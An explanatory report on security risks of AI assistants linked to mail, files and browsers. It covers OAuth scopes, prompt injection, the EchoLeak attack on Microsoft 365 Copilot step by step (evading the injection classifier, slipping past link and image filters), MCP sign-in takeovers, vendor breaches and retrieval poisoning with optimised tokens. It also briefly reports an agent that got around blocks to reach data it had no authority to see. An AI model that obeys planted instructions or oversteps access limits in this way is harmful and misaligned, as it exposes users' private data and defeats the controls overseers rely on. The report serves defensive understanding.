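# Security of AI assistants connected to real accounts: incidents and requirements

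## What can an AI assistant reach once it is connected to real accounts?

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it could use only its training and what the user typed. The assistants that large AI companies sell today also have tools that, depending on the product, let them search a mailbox, open files, browse the web or run code. An assistant that takes several such actions in a row without a new request for each is called an agent.

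Tools increase the damage that a mistake or an attack can do. A chatbot without tools can mislead its user, but an assistant with access to a mailbox can also expose the user's email to other people. The extent of the damage depends on the permissions that the user or an employer granted and on who else can put text in front of the assistant, which is easier to overlook.

### The products

The most familiar kind is the chat assistant with connectors, which let it read from or act in other services. ChatGPT has connectors for services including Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, Slack and GitHub. Notebookcheck reports that paying users can now connect several Gmail accounts and search them all in one conversation. If memory is on, ChatGPT may also retain information it finds there. OpenAI warns in its help page on Google apps that disconnecting an app does not delete old chats or saved memories,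 so details from a mailbox can remain in ChatGPT after the user disconnects it. Google's Gemini has had a similar feature since January 2026, off by default, which draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. The Decoder's *Google taps its massive data advantage with new Gemini feature* describes how a Google vice-president used it to find his licence plate number in a photo.

Workplace assistants can search mail and files from across a company. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail and files the employee has permission to open and passing matching passages to the model. Those passages can come from mail the employee has never opened.

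A browser agent clicks and types in web pages, so it can work in any site where the user has already logged in. It needs no connector because it uses the login stored in the browser. One example is ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which OpenAI launched in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) names Atlas among the products where some features now carry a risk warning.

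Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run on a programmer's own machine, where they read and edit files and execute commands. The files they can reach may contain passwords and keys to cloud services. Providers have since applied the same design to office work. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (his name for a combination of three risky capabilities), the software developer Simon Willison records the arrival of Claude Cowork in January 2026 and ChatGPT Work in July. Anthropic pitched Cowork as Claude Code for everything else. These kinds of product are becoming less distinct, and a single subscription may now include several of them.

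### From sign-in to access token

Most connectors rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one company's software access to an account at another company without sharing the password. Connecting Gmail to ChatGPT works roughly like this. The user picks Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, and ChatGPT sends the browser to Google's own page, where the user signs in. Google then shows the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. If the user approves, Google issues an access token, a credential that software can present in place of a password. The token has a scope, the list of things it permits. ChatGPT attaches the token to every later request, and Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request before answering.

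A single permission scope can cover several actions. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope for Gmail, which covers reading, composing and sending email. Users also can't choose among the requested permissions on Google's screen. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells anyone who gets an error there to go back and select them all. Someone who only wants summaries therefore also gives ChatGPT permission to send email.

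ChatGPT has its own settings for what it may do with a connected app, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that these do not change the permissions granted by the other service. If someone steals a token and uses it outside ChatGPT, ChatGPT's settings do not limit what they can do.

On company accounts, administrators also control what the assistant can reach. A Google or Microsoft administrator decides which scopes ChatGPT may have, and a ChatGPT administrator decides which actions to switch on. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes new read actions available automatically but keeps new write actions off.

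Within those limits the assistant acts with the user's authority. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can open only what the connected account can open. This does limit the assistant, but only loosely in an organisation where people have gained access to many shared folders over the years and forgotten about most of them. An assistant that searches everything will look into an old payroll folder that the employee may never open.

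Many connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching assistants to tools and data. The service or a third party runs an MCP server that offers tools, such as one for searching mail and another for creating a draft. The assistant picks a tool, fills in the details and gets the result back as text. Google has a separate server for each product in Workspace, its office suite, and agents that use these servers inherit the user's permissions. Because the standard is common, a user can connect tools from unrelated suppliers to one assistant, and nobody may have checked what those tools can do together.

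### Why the service cannot tell the assistant from the user

A valid token proves that the user once approved the connection, but not that she intended the current request. Google receives the same call with the same token whether the user asked for it, the model misunderstood her, or a stranger's text steered the model. A browser agent's actions are even harder to tell apart from the user's, because they reach the website through her own browser and login.

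Google has acknowledged the problem, and in November two of its executives, Thota and Calder (2026), announced new controls for agents in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes the company as saying that the older interfaces were meant for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". From 1 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), agents will have to access Workspace through Google's MCP servers or its command-line tool. Outside agents will also need their own client IDs, the identifiers under which applications register with Google. Administrators will then be able to tell agents from ordinary applications, but they still won't know whether the user wanted a particular message sent. To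 check this, Google's new interfaces require the user's confirmation before an agent sends mail, changes who may open a file or makes bulk edits.

Another option is to give the agent its own identity instead of the user's. Hale (2026), in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, reports on a workplace agent that has its own Gmail account. If such an agent writes only from its own address, colleagues can see which messages came from it, but it will still need access to somebody's files to be very useful.

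### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written by a third party that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the system will read his CV.

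The attack works because the model receives instructions and retrieved content as a single sequence. For each answer, the product combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have brought back, such as an email or a web page, into one long text. It splits this text into tokens, the small pieces that the model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data and train the model to respect them, which lowers the odds of an attack succeeding. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the system forces the model to respect them.

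David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older weakness, SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a poorly written website passes them to its database, which executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the input as a command. An LLM has no separate place for the input. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted with untrusted text. David C accepts the similarity but thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a fix that may never come. He prefers to call the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider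 can manipulate into using its powers. A designer should therefore assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can use.

The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something its provider forbids. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the provider.

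### Three conditions for data theft

Willison spelled out three conditions for stealing data with planted text. The assistant must have access to private data, be exposed to content that an attacker can influence, and have some way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, this kind of theft fails.

People tend to underestimate the condition of an outbound channel, a way for data to leave. Data can leave without the assistant appearing to send anything. If an assistant can load an image from a web address, an attacker can have it add private text to the end of that address, and the attacker's server then logs the text. The attacker can also have the assistant put the text in a link, which transmits it when the user clicks.

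With MCP, users can easily meet all three conditions by accident if they connect one tool that reads files, another that fetches web pages and a third that posts messages. Sometimes a single tool meets all three. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish the result.

The conditions identify where theft is possible, but they don't measure how likely it is. Some models resist planted instructions far better than others, and the same model can behave differently from one attempt to the next. The conditions also cover only theft. An attacker can get an assistant to delete files or send a false message to a colleague without getting any data out.

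### A mail assistant, one permission at a time

Suppose a user connects an assistant to her mailbox and asks it for a summary every morning. An attacker who knows her address sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant.

With permission only to read, the assistant already meets two of the three conditions, since the mailbox holds private letters and anyone can add to it. A successful attack can corrupt the summary. The assistant might leave out a warning from her bank, or mention an unpaid bill and give the attacker's phone number. The attacker still can't see her mail as long as the window showing the summary doesn't load outside images or display clickable links. If it does either, permission to read can be enough for theft, as researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed against Microsoft 365 Copilot with EchoLeak. Willison (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down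 ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

If the assistant can also send mail, an attacker can have it forward whatever it finds. The most valuable messages are usually password resets rather than old correspondence, because most online services will reset a forgotten password by mail. The attacker requests a reset at a shop or a bank, has the assistant forward the message, and can take over several accounts this way through one mailbox. In Willison's version of the attack, the assistant also deletes the reset messages afterwards, which requires permission to change the mailbox as well as to send from it. The attacker can also write to the user's colleagues in her name. These attacks fail if the product shows the user each message before sending it and she reads it before approving.

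If an assistant can open web pages, an attacker can plant instructions on any page it might visit and no longer needs the user's email address. The attacker can also make the assistant send out stolen text as part of a web address. This leaves nothing in the user's sent mail and may not trigger a request for approval, because opening a page looks harmless. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this attack in May 2023 with ChatGPT plugins, the forerunners of connectors. One plugin fetched a web page with planted instructions, a second retrieved the latest mail from Gmail, and the first then opened a web address containing a summary of that mail.

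In all of these cases the user started the assistant herself, but she no longer has to. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that tasks in ChatGPT Work can run whenever a Gmail or Slack message arrives or something changes on GitHub. Users can restrict a mail task to certain senders or subjects. Without a tight filter, an attacker can start the assistant by sending an email. Security researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

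### Kinds of failure, and how to read a report of one

Much of what goes wrong with connected assistants involves no planted text. Some failures are ordinary faults in the software around the model, such as a database without a password, a stolen access token, or a bug that shows one customer another customer's chats. These faults would leak data even if the model were flawless. In other cases, an agent exceeds its permission without being attacked. Mohammed Aboul-Magd of the technology firm SandboxAQ described one such case, involving the Australian government, to The National. He said an agent doing research got around blocks and reached data it had no authority to see, and nobody noticed for months.

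Software bugs, manipulation of the model and agents that overstep on their own need different remedies. Developers can fix a bug with a patch, but no patch is likely to end prompt injection permanently, so the remedy there is to restrict what a deceived assistant can do. Guarding against an agent that oversteps without being manipulated requires barriers that work without the model's cooperation, and someone to read the logs. A single incident can involve both a bug and manipulation, as when planted text succeeds only because a programmer left a gap in a link filter.

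News coverage also often fails to distinguish between three things of very different seriousness. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A proof of concept is a working attack that researchers have demonstrated on their own test accounts, like Rehberger's in 2023. It shows that the attack can work, but not whether a criminal has ever tried it. An incident has affected real users, customers or outside organisations, as the Australian case did.

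Reports often cite a flaw's number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of security flaws, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711, which combines a year and a serial number. A flaw can have a number even if it harmed no one. The absence of a number means little, because a provider can fix an assistant on its own servers without requesting one.

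A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score runs from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or above is critical. The base score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs an account or the victim's help, with how badly a successful attack would damage the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. It does not reflect how many people are affected. It also suits prompt injection rather poorly, because the same planted email may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the score does not include the success rate.

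## How have conversations and accounts been exposed without anyone manipulating the model?

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in the ordinary software around the model let some users see the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Many later exposures also had causes that are familiar to any web company, such as a script in a web page, a badly explained setting or a break-in at a supplier.

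### Faults in the web application

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The library reused a pool of connections to Redis. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers, and the next answer went to whichever request was waiting. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next user's request on that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error. When it was of the right type, ChatGPT displayed it as if it belonged to the second user.

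At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused a spike in cancelled requests, so the mix-up became frequent enough for users to notice. Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation.

OpenAI estimated that the bug also exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Another user could have seen their name, email address, payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their card, but not the full card number. This could happen only if someone opened a subscription email sent to the wrong person or visited the page for managing a subscription during that window, so OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger. It gave no figure for the exposed chat titles and reported no fraud.

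OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and had the bug fixed within the week. It also added a check that data returned from the store belongs to the user who requested it. Without that check, a single error in a shared component was enough to show one customer another customer's data.

That month, OpenAI also patched a fault that could have let attackers take over accounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* describes the attack, called web cache deception. Websites often cache, or keep copies of, files that are the same for every visitor, such as the .css files that set a page's fonts and colours. ChatGPT had an address that returned the signed-in user's name, email address and access token. An attacker could add a made-up .css file name to that address and send the link to a victim. When she opened it, ChatGPT returned her details, and the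 cache stored them as if they were a style file. The attacker could then open the same link and collect her token.

Shared chats carry a different risk. When a user publishes a conversation under a public link, anyone who opens it loads a page from ChatGPT's own web address with content that a stranger may have written. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading a user's data on another. But if an attacker gets a script into a ChatGPT page, the browser treats it as ChatGPT's own, and the attacker can do whatever the signed-in visitor can do there. This is called cross-site scripting.

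In October 2026, researchers at Parameter Labs found a way to expose ChatGPT conversations without manipulating the model, according to *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку*, a Russian-language news report by РБК-Украина. The attacker created a public chat that contained a web page preview and a graph. To draw graphs, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a library with an on-screen keyboard for mathematics, which accepted commands without checking them properly. The attacker could use those commands to insert JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, directly into ChatGPT's site.

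The victim only had to open the link while signed in. The script then ran inside her session, so her browser attached her login to every request the script made. The script could send all her private conversations to the attacker's server and act in her name through ChatGPT's internal tools. For someone who uses connectors, the conversations alone could reveal a lot of mail, because the assistant's answers repeat what it finds in the mailbox.

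Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which paid them $5,000. The work was a proof of concept that used only test accounts. OpenAI confirmed the flaw on 21 October, raised its severity to critical and finished fixing it on 26 October. Users did not have to install anything because the fix was on OpenAI's own servers. The researchers still advise people to open links from unknown sources in a private browser window without signing in, because a malicious script there has no session to use.

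Others had already found script flaws in the same feature. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* describes one that involved files in a conversation. A flaw that works only on the attacker's own files harms nobody else, so the researcher worked on making a shared chat load a file that any ChatGPT account could download. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG that is sent to victims* (2025) describes another, CVE-2025-43714 (severity score 6.5), which used SVG, an image format that can contain scripts, and affected ChatGPT until 30 March 2025. OpenAI can patch each flaw, but ChatGPT keeps displaying new kinds of content, and each one gives attackers another place to try a script.

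### Sharing settings and confidentiality labels

In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations through Google, some of them about users' health and relationships. The software was working as designed. When users created a public link, they could tick a box that made the chat discoverable through web searches, and some evidently did not understand what this meant. OpenAI quickly removed the option, called it a short-lived experiment and worked with search engines to take the pages out of their results.

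xAI's assistant Grok had a larger problem of the same kind. Its share button created a public page that search engines could index, and users got no warning of this. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Removing a page from search results makes it harder to find, but anyone who copied it earlier still has the copy.

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot failed to apply a setting that customers had configured correctly. An organisation can label an email as confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process mail with that label. From late January, Copilot's chat summarised labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such rules. In February, BleepingComputer reported on a notice to customers in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a code error. Microsoft had begun to roll out a fix early that month, and it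 did not say how many organisations the fault had affected.

Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, so the direct harm from Copilot's summaries was probably small. The fault is more serious for organisations that use the labels to keep certain subjects, such as a legal dispute, away from an AI system altogether. Only Microsoft's filter keeps labelled mail out of Copilot's answers, so when it failed, customers had to wait for Microsoft to repair it.

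### Suppliers

Users' data also passes through companies they may never have heard of. OpenAI used Mixpanel, a firm that analyses how people use websites, to study traffic on its developer platform. In November 2025 an attacker broke into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a file of OpenAI's data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Warns of Mixpanel Data Breach Impacting API Users*, the file contained developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account or organisation IDs. It contained no chats, passwords, payment details or keys, and people who only used ChatGPT were not affected.

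The theft took place on 9 November, a day after Mixpanel detected a phishing attack by text message. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the stolen dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day. The attacker therefore had more than two weeks to write to developers who didn't know about the theft, although breach notification laws exist to keep such gaps short. Knutsson argues in *Third-party breach exposes ChatGPT account details* that the organisation IDs were especially useful because a fake bill that quotes the right one looks genuine. OpenAI considered phishing the most likely use of the data. It removed Mixpanel from its services and announced stricter security requirements for all its suppliers.

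A breach a year later exposed the conversations themselves. Notion, a service for notes and shared documents, has an assistant called Notion AI. Some of the assistant's answers came from Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models and sells access to them. Fireworks also sorted users' queries by type for Insights, a feature that gives companies statistics on how their staff use AI. Attackers broke into Fireworks and obtained transcripts connected with Insights.

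According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks told its partners about the intrusion on the evening of 2 November 2026, when it was initially thought to involve only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files at Fireworks anyway. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have taken real customer records, and by 8 November the list of stolen data was final. Notion began informing customers on 9 November, a week after the first warning.

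The incident affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas in which teams keep their documents. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives the figure as about 1% of users, which is a different measure because one workspace can have many users. Most of the stolen records lacked the author's name and the workspace's ID, and they left out what the assistant's tools had returned, but they contained everything people had typed. A user who had pasted a password into a chat had to change it at the service that issued it, because deleting the chat does not invalidate the password.

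Fireworks attributed the breach to unauthorised use of internal credentials. According to UA.News, the attacker entered through Fireworks' cloud provider, then reached its development system, and also took customers' payment information and some datasets. Fireworks suspects a financial motive, possibly the resale of stolen access to its models. The company had suffered another data leak as recently as October. Notion's own systems remained intact and its customers' saved notes were apparently safe, so customers could not have discovered the weakness by checking Notion.

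### Two million requests with traceable secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer at the US security firm Dragos, ran an experiment to find out where text goes after a customer sends it to an AI service. Between July and November 2026, he sent nearly two million requests containing fake secrets. These included unique web addresses, passwords, links to private collections of code, and keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that Moore put each secret in a single request to a single provider, so if anyone later used it, he knew which request they had seen and which route it had taken.

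A request often passes through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter offers customers one connection to many models and forwards each request to a company that runs the model they chose. That company may be reselling another firm's service. To find out which company on a route was responsible, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared what happened to the secrets. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that his team mapped about 2,000 routes and that hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify.

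Attackers broke into at least three companies that host models. In the worst case, they stole around 200 AWS keys in late October, tried some within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They looked for stored files and more passwords, tried to run AI models at the account holder's expense and added their own users so they could return. The AWS accounts were bait, but Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* points out that the hosts processed the test requests alongside those of real customers, and that the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too. According to Under30CEO, none of the three hosts knew of the intrusion until Dragos told them.

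The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before the model ran, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the host's systems. Instructions to the model could not have prevented this.

Resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' requests without breaking in, using the platform's standard logging functions. Moore concluded that some resellers passed requests on to people who then tried the fake credentials in them. A customer looking for the cheapest access to a model may therefore be sending text to a seller who can make money from reading it.

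The third finding concerns MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models. Systems there opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", settings that are supposed to stop a provider from storing what it receives. According to *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a Reuters report in The Standard, this happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models independently.

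MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had since stopped doing this, deleted the links, and found no evidence that conversations had reached third parties. The reply could explain many of the visits, but it also confirms that MiniMax stored part of what customers had asked it not to keep. It does not explain why one link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax also did not address later attempts to download private code mentioned in the test requests. Moore could not tell who made those attempts or whether they succeeded.

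The US company Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. It has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had submitted as potentially exposed. OpenRouter dropped three providers, which neither it nor Dragos has named. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label, in some cases as a precaution, from 125 endpoints, the addresses to which it sends requests. Endpoints can regain the label by passing tests, and OpenRouter is adopting Moore's method to check where requests really go.

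The break-ins happened at companies that host models for others, and the snooping at resellers, so none of this shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google leak their users' conversations. Techno-Science (2026) also notes that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Someone who types into ChatGPT or Claude doesn't use a router. Moore recommends that organisations deal directly with a major provider if they cannot run a model on their own machines.

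The method also cannot clear a company. It detects only people who use what they have stolen, so it would have missed anyone who collected conversations but ignored the keys. Nor can it estimate how many real customers lost data. For users of connected assistants, this matters mainly when a product is built on someone else's model. The product's maker chooses the route that text takes to the model, and that text can include private mail once a mailbox is connected.

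### Warnings inside OpenAI

Moore's advice to go directly to a major provider assumes that the provider is well defended. Some OpenAI staff have doubted this. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that employees had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They took these concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The report followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, which did not surprise some former employees.

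The employees' main complaint was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Customers' chats are a separate matter, since a company can protect them better or worse than its technology. The sources are anonymous, and some of their concerns are at least four years old. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI has begun to change its approach. The report gives customers a reason to ask for evidence of good security, such as independent audits, before relying on a provider's size or reputation.

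### Signing in through MCP

Ordinary faults in the sign-in that links an assistant to a service can also expose an account. With OAuth, a developer usually registers an application in advance with a service such as Google. The service gives the application a client ID and records the web addresses to which the service may return users after they sign in. This works badly for MCP, where any assistant might need to connect to any server, including one where it isn't registered. Many MCP servers therefore let software register itself when it first connects, supplying its own name and return address.

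An attacker can register in the same way. Registration alone doesn't give the attacker access to anyone's data, because the user still has to approve the connection. To take over an account, the attacker needs a second flaw that bypasses the user's approval.

One such flaw comes from the way companies build MCP servers. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that most of these servers are a layer in front of an older service. Such a server registers many assistants, each with its own ID, but uses one fixed ID with the older service. The older service therefore can't distinguish between the assistants and records only that the user has approved the MCP server.

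Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user connects her real assistant through the MCP server. The older service asks for her approval and stores a cookie, a small record in her browser, so that it need not ask again.
2. The attacker registers a client of his own with the MCP server and gives a web address he controls as its return address.
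3. He sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for his client.
4. She clicks on it. The MCP server passes the request to the older service under its fixed ID, and the service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
5. The MCP server completes the sign-in and sends her browser to the attacker's address with a one-time code.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use the service as if he were her.

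The user might see a page flash by, but she isn't asked to approve anything. To prevent this, the MCP server must itself request her approval for each newly registered client before it contacts the older service. It must also tie that approval to the browser where she gave it. Otherwise the attacker can click through the approval page on his own computer and send the victim a link to the next step.

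Obsidian Security found similar one-click account takeovers at several well-known organisations and reported them privately. In December 2026, Salt Labs described further cases at three services, where open registration combined with a second flaw let an attacker take over an account with one click. Both teams reported vulnerabilities rather than incidents. Because Salt Labs did not name the three services, their customers cannot tell whether their accounts were at risk.

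In all of these cases, the MCP server's developers were honest but had made a mistake. Someone running a malicious server would not need the trick, because users would approve the server's access themselves.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held an access token for each connection. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the theft began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

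Salesforce answered the attackers' requests because they came with valid tokens. The attackers did not have to deceive Drift's model or sign in as an employee. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not help because a service asks for it when a person signs in, not each time a program presents a token.

The attackers also searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake (a data storage service) that people had written into support requests over the years. Each could give access to another system. The attackers used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. This ended access through Drift, but each customer still had to search its own records for exposed passwords and keys and replace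 each one.

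## How can an email or a web page make an assistant leak private data?

Someone who can put text in front of a model may need no credentials, unlike the thieves who used stolen tokens to copy Salesforce records through Drift. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw, which let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Microsoft had several defences against such an attack, and the researchers had to bypass each one.

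### EchoLeak, step by step

Only an organisation's staff can use its Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. Copilot searches that email along with her files, her Teams chats and the company's internal sites.

The first defence was a classifier, a program that checks incoming text for planted instructions and is meant to block them before they reach the model. Aim Labs says its researchers evaded it by addressing their instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI or Copilot in the email. Requests to gather information and pass it on are common in office mail, so a filter strict enough to catch this email would probably block a lot of legitimate mail too.

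The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that it seemed relevant to. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many workplace subjects, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics.

After reading the email, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and add it to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker. This input contained the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had fetched for the question, and some details about the user and her organisation. The attacker could therefore steal only what Copilot had loaded for that conversation, and had little control over the selection.

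Aim Labs still had to get the data out. It first tried to have Copilot show the employee a link, but Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Those answers were written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, a link's address can go right beside the link's text or further down the page, like a footnote. Copilot's filter recognised only the first form, so a link in the second form reached the employee, who would still have had to click on it.

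An image needs no click, because the browser loads it automatically. The footnote form also worked for images, but the browser blocked them. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's site was not on it. The researchers searched the list for a site that would pass a request on. They found a SharePoint service that did so, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found a Teams service that would fetch any web address for anyone. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

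The email also contained an instruction to its recipient not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image. The attack counts as zero-click because she only had to ask Copilot a suitable question, which is ordinary use of the product.

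### How serious was EchoLeak?

Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected. In GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation as of 14 June but judged that criminals could automate the attack.

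The record also contains two severity scores. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is below the critical range. Both agreed that the attack was easy, needed no account and exposed confidential data. Microsoft's score was higher because it also counted damage beyond the flawed component and a small effect on data integrity. News reports usually give only the higher score.

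Aim Labs' two accounts appear to differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. The detailed account says that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, a shorter page of questions and answers, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. Both say that a great many organisations were probably at risk, which the shorter page attributes to Copilot's default configuration.

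Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit, though the attack on this real product remained a proof of concept. They worked from published material and did not run the attack, so their assessment of which defences would have stopped it is theoretical. They expect that a strict list of permitted addresses would have blocked the zero-click leak, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough by itself.

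Researchers had demonstrated hiding stolen data in a web address before EchoLeak, in a dozen products by Willison's count. According to Aim Labs, the earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious content or could take only very limited data. With EchoLeak, the attacker could send the content unasked and wait for the assistant to read it.

### Would the assistant find the planted message?

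A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and an assistant passes only a few of them to the model. A planted email does nothing unless the assistant fetches it. Many experiments skip this step by putting the hostile text directly into the model's input, so they can't show how often an attack would reach the model.

Many assistants choose what to fetch by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns the user's question and each document into long lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and each document's vector, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction, and fetches the documents with the highest values. If it fetches five, a planted message has to score higher than the genuine document that would otherwise rank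 fifth.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how hard it is to get a hostile text retrieved. They used 11 public document collections on subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million items. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary questions and planted one hostile text per question. Each text was an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. Without any preparation, the hostile texts never appeared among the first five results in any collection.

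Copying the user's expected question into the hostile text helped, but unreliably. In a collection of debating arguments, it got the text fetched only about 20% of the time. The researchers did much better by searching for a short string of tokens to put in front of the text. Their program started with random ten-token strings and measured how close each one brought the text's vector to the question's. It kept the best fifth, generated new strings that favoured their tokens, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The resulting strings often make no sense to a human reader.

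With five to ten such tokens, the hostile text was fetched almost every time in 7 of the 11 collections. In the two hardest collections, about 15 tokens raised the rate above 80%. Finding the tokens took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model tested.

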